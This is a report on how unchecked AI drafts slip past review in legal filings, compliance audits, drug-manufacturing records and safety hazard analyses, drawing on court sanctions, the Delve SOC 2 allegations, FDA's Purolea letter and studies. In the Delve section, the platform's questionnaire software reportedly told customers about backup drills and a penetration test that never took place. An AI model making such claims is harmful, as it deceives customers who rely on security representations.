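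Tests of unreviewed AI drafts give a better idea of the risk. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as fake if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The share of fake citations fell from about 25% in early models to 1.23% in the best model of 2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models may do better, but progress was not steady.

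Even a low rate can be a problem in a document with many citations. If errors occur independently, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fake at the lower rate and a 74% chance at the higher one. A lawyer who spot-checks three citations and finds them sound therefore learns little about the other 17. Liu and her colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

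### Where the checking broke down

In *Noland*, an employment dispute, the plaintiff's lawyer used AI tools to draft his appeal briefs and did hardly any checking. He had not read the cases or the final text, and 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in the opening brief were fabricated. One supposed quotation contained the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in the decision he cited, as a word search would have shown in seconds. According to The Habitat Group, he said he had not known that AI could hallucinate, and the court fined him $10,000.

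Most of the cases cited in the brief in *Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime* were real, so confirming that they existed would not have helped much. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025) quotes the lawyers' explanation that lead counsel had looked up the cases and found them genuine and relevant. But nobody had compared the quotations with the opinions word for word, so the check could not find the error.

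Several lawyers can work on a document without anyone checking it. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, lawyers at two firms collaborated on a brief. One forwarded an outline without telling his colleagues that he had prepared it partly with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. Neither firm checked the citations. Michael Wilner, appointed by the court to handle disputes in the case, noticed two errors. The ABA Journal reports that an associate thanked him for catching them and assured him that the firm had updated the citations in a revised brief. The revised brief was still wrong, and Wilner did not learn that AI was responsible until he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves.

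The lawyers who received the outline had reason to take it for a colleague's research. They might have been more suspicious if they had known how he produced it, but Rule 11 required them to check it either way. The correction is harder to excuse, because the lawyers treated two bad citations as isolated slips when they were good evidence that nobody had checked the rest. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the court called it a coverup when lawyers deleted fake cases from a brief but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported.

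In a similar case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a new lawyer prepared a memorandum, and the senior lawyer supervising her work did not read the cases it cited. A local lawyer then signed and filed it at the senior lawyer's request without checking them either. After the errors came to light, the senior lawyer fired the new lawyer. The court faulted the senior lawyer and the local lawyer. The local lawyer's signature was no evidence that the citations were accurate, because he had relied on the senior lawyer, who had relied on the draft.

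Large firms try to prevent this with formal procedures. In April 2026, however, AI errors got into a court filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prominent American law firms, even though it had AI policies, training and a second review. Opposing counsel found the errors. The case shows that having a second review is poor evidence that a particular document is sound. Second reviews may still be useful, since nobody outside the firm knows how many errors they catch.

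The firm in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026) also had a written policy requiring lawyers to independently verify AI output, but a lawyer still filed hallucinated material. *From Process to Evidence* argues that the policy failed to specify how much verification the tool and task required. That gap explains subtle errors better than invented cases, which almost any check would expose. More likely, nobody made sure the lawyer followed the policy.

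A lawyer can also check one version and file another, as the lawyer in *JMOR Properties* said he had. In the case Barago describes, the lawyers blamed a law clerk for filing an earlier version, and the court accused them of resorting to "a blame game". Courts have good reason to doubt this excuse unless the lawyer can produce the corrected file and show when he made it.

The same failure can occur without AI. Above the Law's *It's Not An AI Hallucination, It's Lazy Editing Of A Human Paralegal* (2026) describes a lawyer who reviewed only the first draft of a brief. A paralegal then made disastrous changes to the citations, and apparently no lawyer looked at them before filing. The court said his claim to have "thoroughly reviewed" the brief strained credulity. Unlike a ban on AI, a citation check on the final version would have helped him.

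### Judges sign drafts too

In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a decision in a securities case that contained made-up quotations and wrong descriptions of earlier rulings. Around the same time Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that named the wrong parties in a case about diversity programs in public education. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said the documents had gone out before their offices had finished their usual review.

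In both cases, the losing side's lawyers noticed the errors. They had a reason to read the ruling closely, but pointing out a judge's mistakes can be awkward for a lawyer who will appear before that judge again. Rule 11 does not apply to judges, so neither judge faced the fines that judges can impose on lawyers.

A judge's error can also do more damage, because the parties must obey the order and other people may cite it. UNC Law Library describes how easily false material spread from the ruling in *Mata*. The judge attached one of the fake opinions as an example, watermarked to show that it should not be cited. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its text as if it were genuine, including links to other fake cases. Within days, they replaced the text with an image.

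In a survey cited by *From Process to Evidence*, more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded said they used at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research. An advisory committee of the New York courts says a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. The distinction is sound, but it is hard to maintain if the draft contains a false account of an earlier case, because a judge who relies on that account has let the software supply part of the reasoning, even if she made the final decision herself.

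### Do certificates make lawyers check?

Some judges have responded by requiring a separate certification from lawyers. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring them to certify either that they had used no generative AI in their filings or that a person would check anything it had drafted against traditional sources. More recent rules make the certification part of the filing itself. New York's court system adopted a model rule, effective June 2026, that individual judges may choose to apply. It requires people who use AI to "carefully review" their filings and ensure that they contain no fictitious material, and by signing, they certify that they did. Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to require filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

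Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring a certificate with every filing but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed the requirement as a penalty in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), ordering a firm to provide certificates for two years. It also fined two of the firm's lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months.

There does not seem to be a documented case of a lawyer filing a separate AI certificate that turned out to be false. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they know AI is unreliable and then file its errors anyway. Under rules like New York's model rule, the ordinary signature also serves as the certificate, so anyone who signs a filing that cites an invented case has certified something false.

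Nobody appears to have measured whether certificates change behavior. The number of cases kept rising after judges introduced certificates, but so did AI use. New York could provide a useful comparison because only some judges there will adopt the model rule. Researchers could check the citations in all filings before both groups of judges, including filings nobody challenged. They would also need figures from before the rule, because judges who have seen many fake citations may be the most likely to adopt it.

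In principle, a certificate could help a lawyer who does not know the risk, as the lawyer in *Noland* said was true of him, by reminding him of it just before he files. It would help less with a lawyer who knows the risk and files anyway. National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a lawyer filed a motion with false citations. The court ordered him to explain, and his explanation contained another false citation. Days before the hearing, he filed a brief with more. A certificate will probably not stop someone who ignores a judge's direct order. The judge eventually entered default judgment against the client because of the lawyer's conduct.

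Financial penalties are usually mild. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 American decisions involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette*, where the briefs contained 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. Suppose a lawyer values her time at $300 an hour and a proper check takes two hours. If a $3,000 penalty were her only risk, skipping the check would save her money on average as long as the chance of a penalty was below 20%. But she also risks her reputation, her client's case and a malpractice claim.

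Courts also tend to be more lenient with lawyers who admit their mistakes. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* contrasts *Couvrette* with another Oregon case, in which a firm promptly admitted to two fake citations, took corrective steps and satisfied the court. Leniency encourages lawyers to correct errors quickly, which saves everyone time. But it also makes it less risky to file unchecked work and apologize later, so it works best for a first mistake.

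### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

An AI system may not save lawyers much time if they must read every case it cites. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that efficiency gains from AI correspondingly increase the need to check its output by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. His reasons are that AI systems have no reliable connection to reality, that users cannot see how the systems reach their answers, and that lawyers have overriding duties of honesty to the court. A lawyer therefore cannot accept a small risk of error in exchange for speed, as someone drafting an advertisement might.

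*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, replies that checking was always part of the job. Lawyers already verify memos from junior colleagues and reports from experts, and editing a decent draft is faster than writing one from scratch. It also points out that Yuvaraj has no data on how long verification takes, and that legal research products increasingly validate citations themselves. It claims that even before AI, many litigators never read the cases they relied on.

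A British lawyer with over 30 years in practice objected in the comments that fake cases create a new kind of work. A lawyer can find and read a case cited in a textbook, but she may search for a long time before she can be sure that an invented case doesn't exist. She also has to worry about what the AI left out.

As a rough example, suppose AI saves a lawyer four hours of drafting on a brief with 20 citations. Reading the relevant part of each case, at 12 minutes per case, also takes four hours, but a careful lawyer who found the cases herself would have read them anyway, so using AI doesn't add most of that time. The added time is spent on fake cases. At GPT-5.1's rate, the brief would contain about 1.3 of them, and if each took half an hour to rule out and replace, she would still save more than three hours. She would save less if an important argument depended on a fake case and she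 had to rewrite it.

Yuvaraj's argument is therefore too pessimistic about citations, at least for lawyers who already read the cases they cited. It is stronger for lawyers who didn't, because AI would save them a lot of time if they still didn't read the cases, and perhaps none if courts forced them to start. It is also stronger for omitted cases, which lawyers may not discover by reading the cited ones.

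Automatic checking reduces the work of verifying a brief but does not eliminate it. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI systems to find them. GPT-5 with search tools found 84% of the errors, but about 60% of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code running Opus 4.8 found 63%, and about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. Most systems caught over 80% of invented cases and mismatched names. They had much more trouble with wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbering.

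Access to sources also affects the cost of checking citations. The free American database that the systems searched lacked some real cases, and weaker models tended to report these as fake. Canadian lawyers and litigants can look up most modern decisions for free in a single database, CanLII, so the same check is cheaper for them than for an American without a commercial subscription.

### Why courts find errors that other fields miss

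A lawyer benefits directly from exposing an opponent's fake case because it weakens the opponent's argument and credibility, and sometimes she also gets paid for it. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the plaintiff's counsel found six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. The other side called them formatting errors and filed more, until the appeal papers contained 23 fake citations.

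It is also unusually easy to check whether a published decision exists, because anyone with access to a good database can do it without the signer's cooperation. By contrast, a patient's allergy or an insurer's reason for a denial may be recorded only in confidential files. There is no opposing party to check a doctor's note, and few patients appeal denials. Hospitals and insurers could therefore have far more unchecked AI errors than courts and still produce far fewer public cases.

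Opponents do not always check, however. In *Noland* the defendants answered the plaintiff's arguments on their merits, and the court imposed sanctions on its own initiative. OECD's *Mississippi Lawyers Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2026) describes a contract dispute in which lawyers on both sides filed fabricated citations. An opponent without a lawyer may not have the means to check. Liu and colleagues note that when filers skip the check, the burden falls on opposing counsel, law clerks and judges.

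Courts mostly find the errors that are easy to prove, such as invented cases. A brief that slightly overstates a real case may look like ordinary advocacy. Invented facts can be harder to check than invented law because checking them may require the trial record. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT had made up police testimony in a murder appeal.

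Even simple errors in public documents can go unnoticed for years. Liu and colleagues tested their system on briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021 and found more than ten citation mistakes made by the human authors. These were only typos, and the standard of citation in those courts is high.

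## How do compliance certificates and audits get issued without real checks?

A company that receives a security report on a supplier usually cannot see the evidence behind it, whereas a lawyer can look up the cases in an opponent's brief. The company has to trust that the auditor, whom the supplier chose and paid, examined that evidence.

### How a SOC 2 report should come about

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls, such as rules on who can open customer data and how quickly former employees lose access. Many American businesses ask for one before they let a software supplier handle their data. The supplier describes its systems, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The accounting firm then designs tests, runs them and forms an opinion. A Type I report covers whether the controls are well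 designed on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year.

Suppose a supplier says it closes every departing employee's account within a day. One auditor takes a list of leavers from the personnel records, picks 25 at random and compares each leaving date with the system log. If the supplier misses its deadline for 10% of leavers, this auditor has a 93% chance of finding at least one late closure. Another auditor, who accepts the written policy and a screenshot of one closed account, will probably find none. Either auditor could report that they noted no exceptions.

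In *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, Boulay, an accounting firm that sells these audits, advises buyers to ask how an auditor forms its findings, because conclusions should come only after testing. The professional rules also require independence, so whoever runs the controls, or sells the supplier help with running them, should not judge whether they work.

### Why both sides may prefer speed

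The supplier usually wants the report because a customer has asked for it, so each week of testing can delay a sale. Vendors of compliance software use this in their advertising. During a technology conference, one vendor, Scytale, sent an LED truck around New York with the message that your prospect has just asked for a SOC 2 report and you don't have one (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*).

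The customer's staff are often in a hurry too, because they want to start using the product. A report on file also protects them if something later goes wrong, even if they never read it. Once the supplier hands it over, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on", as Corporate Compliance Insights puts it. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, says buyers have to interpret these reports, not just collect them.

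Compliance platforms give auditors another incentive to issue clean reports. They sell software that gathers evidence and supplies template policies, and many also introduce their clients to an auditor. Suppose a platform sends a small audit firm 200 clients a year, each paying $3,000. The firm risks $3,000 by refusing one client a clean report, but $600,000 by annoying the platform. Boulay argues that platforms should not choose the auditor. The argument is sound, although Boulay has a commercial interest in making it.

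Supervision of compliance audits is weaker than that of listed companies' audits. Oliver notes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that state boards govern individual accountants and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission gets involved when public companies are affected. He finds it less clear who checks the reports that private companies use to win contracts, or whether anyone monitors how many nearly identical reports one firm signs.

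### The leaked files at Delve

Delve, a compliance platform founded in 2023, promised to use AI agents to get companies through this process in days. It went through the startup program Y Combinator and raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million, according to Analytics Drift. No regulator or court appears to have ruled publicly on the allegations against it.

In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed several hundred Delve clients, alleging that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, wrote to clients that the claims were false and the reports valid. But he confirmed that human error had exposed the spreadsheet and that it linked to draft audit reports.

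In March 2026, a group of anonymous clients published *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), its analysis of the files. The group alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without real checks. The group had 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II.

Of the 494 reports, 493 contain the same sentence about scanning devices for security problems. News coverage often describes this as 493 nearly identical reports, but one shared sentence proves little, since suppliers with similar systems can reasonably use the same standard wording.

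All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test certain controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to the reports, no client had a security incident, lost a customer, or made a significant change to its key staff or their roles during its audit period. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report. Even if each company independently had a 95% chance of going through its audit period without a significant staff change, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 590,000. Standard wording doesn't explain these test results, because they concern events at individual businesses.

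DeepDelver also found drafts that contained test results and the auditor's favorable opinion before the client had filled in its own details. Some rows of the spreadsheet had random letters such as "sdf" in place of a company name, and the matching drafts contained finished audit conclusions about "sdf". The group describes who should write each part of a report and who, by its account, wrote it at Delve.

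| Part of the report | Who should write it | Who wrote it, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | Auditor | Delve's template |
| Management's statement | Company, often from a template | Delve's template, signed by the client |
| Description of the system | Company | Delve's template, plus a few paragraphs and two diagrams from the client |
| List of controls | Company, often with an adviser | Delve's template |
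| Tests and results | Auditor | Delve's template |

A platform could innocently fill in the results it expects if an auditor then did the tests and corrected any errors. Delve told one client that the draft was only a starting point, according to DeepDelver. If auditors worked that way, at least some final reports should differ from their drafts. The group compared drafts with published final reports, including those of two named clients, and found that the text was identical except for the auditor's digital signature. That supports the allegation, though a careful auditor who found no problems would also have left the draft unchanged. The auditors' own test records would show whether they did the tests, but those records are not public.

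### What the clients and the audit firms did

Delve's accusers say its platform offered them ready-made minutes of board meetings that had not taken place, ten default risks for the risk assessment, and policies describing security measures they did not have. They admit they knew the policies were inaccurate and adopted them anyway, because rewriting them would have taken a week. They also say that a public page listing their security measures was available before they had done any work, and that it helped them close deals. By their account, the platform recorded completed training and background checks for some employees who had done nothing.

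These admissions make the account somewhat more believable, since they embarrass the people making them. They also show that a client can take part in review theater without planning a fraud, by relying on somebody else to check, as the robo-signers did. When the clients worried that the material would not pass an audit, Delve reportedly told them that no client had ever failed one. This reassured them, although an audit that nobody fails may not be testing anything.

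Some customers never looked at the finished report. Others asked for the latest risk assessment or the penetration test, in which a specialist tries to break into the system. The clients could not answer honestly and lost several deals. The customers who asked for the document behind a claim did the check that the audit should have done.

DeepDelver alleges that over six months more than 99% of Delve's clients went through one of two audit firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001, an international security standard. It describes both as Indian operations with little more than mailing addresses in the United States. An auditor's location is poor evidence of bad work, although it would matter if Delve had told clients that the firms were American. The price is better evidence. When a member of the group contacted Gradient directly, a director offered both audits for less than $2,000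 in total. At $50 an hour, that pays for fewer than 40 hours across both audits, including writing the reports. Development Corporate, a business blog and a weak source on this point, reports that Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve. The denial is hard to reconcile with a leaked spreadsheet titled "Ongoing Accorp audits".

### Delve's reply and what followed

Delve's *Response to misleading claims* denied that the company issues audit reports. It said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and are solely responsible for the final opinions. It also said that clients may bring their own auditor and that compliance frameworks naturally produce standardized text. The last point answers the complaint about shared sentences, but not the one about identical facts.

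In a later, more apologetic statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, halting any automation that touched audit workflows, and clarifying that its templates were only starting points. It also offered free repeat audits, which it said independent SOC 2 auditors would carry out. These steps address the problems the accusers described, but a company might take them to calm its customers even if the accusations were false.

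Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretenses, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign of fabricated claims and selected screenshots. The files may have got out that way, and if so, readers have reason to look for missing context. But the theft would not explain why a draft about "sdf" contained an auditor's opinion.

Delve faced commercial consequences within weeks. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that clients including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced moves to rival platforms, and on April 4 Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar confirmed that Y Combinator and the company had parted ways. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certificates may be liable if the certificates are flawed.

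Even if every allegation is true, some of these clients may have had good security. One client, Scape, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls "exist and operate independently of Delve". As with the robo-signed foreclosures, an unchecked statement can still be correct. But if the allegations are true, Scape's customers would have only its word for this, and they had asked for a SOC 2 report to avoid relying on that.

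### Templates in a product sold as AI

Delve sold its product as AI, but the accusers say it contained very little AI. They describe pre-filled forms, screenshots that employees took by hand, and a chatbot that gave generic advice and often told employees that their evidence was insufficient. If so, the chatbot was stricter than the auditors. Kaushik disputes this account and points to more than 600 automated tests.

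If the accusers are right, copying a template was enough to produce these reports, so a ban on AI drafting would not have prevented them. Nor would the affair be evidence that language models make mistakes in audits.

As with insurers' denial letters, though, AI could make this scheme harder to uncover. DeepDelver's evidence depends heavily on clumsy copying, which a language model could avoid by inventing different board minutes and test results for each client. Investigators would then have to look for the evidence behind each report, which takes far longer than searching for a copied sentence.

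AI did play a part at one step, answering the long security questionnaires that large customers often send suppliers. In the questionnaire the group describes, Delve's software answered about 70% of the questions. It drew on the policies the clients had adopted, so its answers to the customer described backup drills and a 200-hour penetration test that had never happened. Kaushik cites the same 70% as proof that the AI works. Both accounts can be right, because the software can answer questions fluently even when the policies it draws on are false.

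### BF Borgers: copied workpapers without AI

The case against the American audit firm BF Borgers ended in an official order, unlike the Delve allegations. In May 2024 the SEC charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, over audits and reviews included in more than 1,500 public company filings since January 2021. Auditors keep workpapers, which record what they tested and what they found. According to the SEC, the firm's staff copied workpapers from earlier engagements, changed the dates, and passed them off as records of the current engagement.

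The copied papers described planning meetings that never happened and stated that Borgers and a second reviewer had approved the work, when neither had reviewed it. The SEC found that audits for at least three quarters of the firm's 369 clients in that period fell short of the required standards. The firm and its owner agreed to pay a combined $14 million and accepted a permanent ban on practicing before the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings.

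American rules require audit workpapers to show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. These entries let an inspector follow what happened, but they are also the easiest part of an audit to fake. A second reviewer is supposed to protect investors when the first is careless, but BF Borgers copied the second sign-off just as it copied the first, and could have done the same with a third.

BF Borgers's size made its fraud worse because hundreds of companies paid it for audits, and their investors could not tell a real audit from a copy. After the SEC's order, even clients that had kept honest accounts could not use the firm's reports in new filings and had to find another auditor.

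### What audit regulators ask about AI

Audit firms now use AI to read contracts, pick out unusual transactions and draft workpapers. In June 2025, the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, published a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools, some of which use AI. The firms had procedures for testing and approving a tool before staff could use it, but they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. Any figures they kept mostly measured how often people used the tools.

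The same high usage figures can accompany better or worse audits. A tool that examines all of a company's 400,000 payments may find frauds that a sample of 60 would miss. It may also flag 3,000 payments as unusual, and a team with time to examine only 100 may approve the rest unchecked.

The effect of AI on audit quality is hard to measure, which partly excuses the firms. Suppose inspectors grade whole audits as acceptable or defective, and AI raises the defective share from 10% to 15%. A firm would need grades for nearly 700 audits done with AI and as many done without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Few firms inspect close to that many. They could learn more, and faster, by grading individual workpapers, because a single audit contains hundreds of them.

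Alongside the review, the FRC published guidance on AI in audits, including an example of a tool that helps auditors choose which accounting entries to test. The guidance covers what a firm should document about such a tool and how fully it should explain the tool's workings, though firms may take other approaches. An inspector can use good documentation to judge whether a tool suited the task, but not whether anyone followed up what it found on a particular audit.

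In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. In July 2024, its staff summarized conversations with audit firms about generative AI. At the time, firms used it mainly for administration and research. They said that the person using the tool remained responsible for the result, and that supervisors were expected to review the work to the same standard as work done without AI. Since those conversations, the tools have become able to do far more of the audit itself.

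It is sensible to hold AI-prepared workpapers to the same standard as a junior auditor's, but reviewing them may take more work. When a junior auditor has compared 25 invoices with delivery records, her supervisor can ask what the odd ones looked like and notice any hesitation. If AI wrote the workpaper, the supervisor may have to open some of the invoices to learn whether the comparison happened. The supervisor also needs to know which documents the tool received, since a workpaper can describe 25 invoices convincingly when the tool could read only 20. A firm that budgets less time for reviewing AI-prepared workpapers because they look cleaner has in practice lowered its standard.

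### The survey that links skipped checks to fines

Enhesa, a company that tracks regulations for businesses, surveyed 273 senior decision makers in compliance, safety, law and related fields at multinationals with at least 5,000 employees. Trade publications reported the results in the fall of 2026. *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026) reports that 40% of teams always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. According to EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026), 37% of teams that skip verification entirely reported a regulatory fine, compared with 13% of those that don't.

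Both headlines go beyond the survey's evidence. The survey covered who had received a fine, but the published figures don't show whether the fines were higher or whether skipping checks led to them. Hodge (2026), in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*, stays closer to the evidence and reports only that teams that skip checks are more likely to report a fine.

A finding that unchecked AI is expensive also helps Enhesa sell its services. *From legal complexity to clarity*, a slide presentation by one of its managers (Rolim, 2025), promotes human expertise "enhanced by AI". This interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but a sponsor chooses which questions to ask and which comparisons to publish.

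Chance is probably not the whole explanation. The coverage does not give the number of teams that skip verification entirely, and that group may be much smaller than the 40% that often act without expert review. If it included only 30 teams, about 11 of them reported a fine, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 54%, which is still above 13%.

A more serious problem is that the two groups may differ in other ways. An understaffed department facing hundreds of new rules has more reason to skip checks and is more likely to miss a deadline and be fined, with or without AI. This difference would have to be large to explain the whole gap by itself. If half of overstretched departments and only 5% of the others were fined, regardless of how they used AI, then about 71% of the departments that skip checks would have to be overstretched, compared with 18% of the rest. Several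 smaller differences, in industry, country or management, could together explain the gap too.

Regulators can take years to impose a fine, so some of these fines may punish conduct from before the team used AI. A fine may even have pushed a company to adopt AI in a hurry. People at fined companies may also be quicker to recall, or admit, that nobody checked the output.

In the same survey, 56% of teams said they had already had a bad outcome tied to incorrect or unverified AI output. That question is at least directly about AI, but the answers depend on respondents' own judgment of what caused the problem. A better study would trace each fine to the decision that led to it and check whether AI had given wrong advice that an expert would have caught. A company could also have an expert review a random half of its AI-generated guidance before anyone acts on it, then compare how many mistakes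 from each half reach its operations.

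## What happens when AI writes safety and manufacturing documents?

Enhesa's survey does not link any fine to a particular piece of unchecked AI advice. However, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited a drug manufacturer in a warning letter for failing to review documents that AI had written.

### The Purolea warning letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. When FDA investigators inspected its factory in October 2025, the firm told them it used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had written drug specifications, procedures, and the master production or control records, which set out how to make and check each batch. FDA wrote in its April 2 letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), that a firm using AI this way must make sure the documents are accurate and comply with the rules, which Purolea had failed to do.

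The regulation it broke, 21 CFR 211.22(c), requires a drug manufacturer's quality unit to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The quality unit is the group legally responsible for approving or rejecting procedures, records and batches. The regulation does not mention AI, but it applies no matter who or what wrote the procedure.

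The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without process validation, which means showing with data that a manufacturing process reliably produces what the specification calls for. The owner replied that she had not known about this requirement and that, in FDA's paraphrase, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

FDA did not object to the use of AI as such, and *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) cites an attorney who made the same point. Purolea had already stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI, an authorized member of its quality unit must review and clear whatever the AI produces. FDA also asked how the firm would verify the drugs still on the market, and advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit its whole operation.

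The review requirement alone might not have prevented the missing validation. A reviewer who had never heard of process validation could read every AI-written procedure carefully and still approve it. The consultant is a better remedy for that problem because he or she would know what the documents should contain.

FDA's letter to Purolea shows how the agency applies an old rule to AI drafts, but it is poor evidence that AI makes a careful manufacturer less safe. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the factory. Purolea had not tested its finished drugs for microbes or its ingredients for identity and purity, and its quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. It also sold unapproved treatments for shingles and genital herpes. Quality Digest argues that these were the real problems and that everything in the letter about AI is "downstream of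 them". That seems right, since a firm that neglected its batch records would probably have neglected procedures written by a consultant too. FDA did not point to a false statement in any of the AI-written documents, and nobody outside the firm knows what the owner asked the AI.

### The missing row

If the owner's account is true, the AI's mistake was an omission, and omissions are a particular problem in safety documents. In a hazard analysis, analysts search systematically for ways a product or process could cause harm, list these hazards, judge how serious each one is, and decide on safeguards. Suppose AI drafts the following analysis for a company that makes skin creams.

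| Step | What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Receive ingredients | Supplier sends the wrong substance | Lab tests the identity of each delivery |
| Weigh ingredients | Operator weighs out too much | Second operator checks the printout from the scale |
| Mix | Active ingredient collects at the bottom | Lab tests samples from the top and bottom of the tank |
| Fill tubes | Machine uses the wrong label | Scanner reads the code on every tube |

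The reviewer checks the four rows against the factory's records and finds them all correct. But the company uses the same tank for a medicated cream and a baby lotion, and the table has no row for cleaning it. Even if she had a 95% chance of spotting a mistake in any row, checking the rows would not reveal this hazard, because none of them is wrong.

She could find the omission by asking an operator to describe a working day. He would mention cleaning the tank, and she would see that the table skips it. Whatever she compares with the table has to be independent of it. If the same AI had written a list of steps from the same incomplete manual, that list could leave out cleaning too. Comparing steps wouldn't reveal a hazard missing from a step the table does cover, such as metal fragments from a worn mixing blade. To find that, she would need experience with mixing machines or a record of past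 problems with them.

Missing hazards are harder to notice in longer tables. A knowledgeable reader may well notice that a hazard is missing from a table of four rows, but AI can produce 300 rows just as easily, and she may take the number of hazards as a sign that the table is complete.

### What AI adds to a hazard analysis

AI can also find possible failures that people left out. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) studied software that plans radiation treatment for cancer patients, which includes outlining the tumor and nearby organs on a scan. Experts had already analyzed the software twice, and the larger analysis listed 290 ways its use could go wrong. Medical physicists, engineers and software developers who knew the software then used four language models to look for more.

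The models proposed 190 possible failures. The team rejected 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant and removed 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones. It scored each from 1 to 10 for severity, likely frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three scores. The average result was 36. Only three failures scored above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study.

The highest-scoring risk was that users skip a quality check because they assume the software or a colleague has already done it (8 × 5 × 9 = 360). The second was that people leave the responsibility to others without saying so, and the third was that nobody has the job of checking the contours. The most serious risks the AI added were therefore that people would not do the review the treatment depended on. Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible but said their own procedures made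 them less likely.

The models were worse at judging risks than at suggesting them. Their scores averaged 110, three times as high as the experts'. A team that relied on those scores would probably have seen far more risks rated high and might have overlooked the three that mattered.

The study doesn't show what AI would have missed by itself, because experts steered the models with repeated questions, sorted the results, and looked only for failures that earlier teams had not listed. To measure that, researchers could give the models a description of the software without the earlier analyses and count how many of the 290 known failures they miss. At least two of the four models, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were well behind the best available by the time the study came out.

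### What AI gets wrong about risk

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 hazard analyses from real car projects. All concerned one malfunction, in which the car produces drive force the driver did not ask for. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, engineers rate how badly people could be hurt, how often the driving situation arises, and how easily those involved could avoid harm. A lookup table turns these ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

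The nine models received a description of each driving situation and three worked examples. They were nearly always right about who was in danger. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the best model scored only 0.20 for capturing the chain of events the engineers described. A major reason was that the models left out important circumstances. An AI judge gave these scores, and its ratings closely followed those of certified engineers in a sample of 180 answers.

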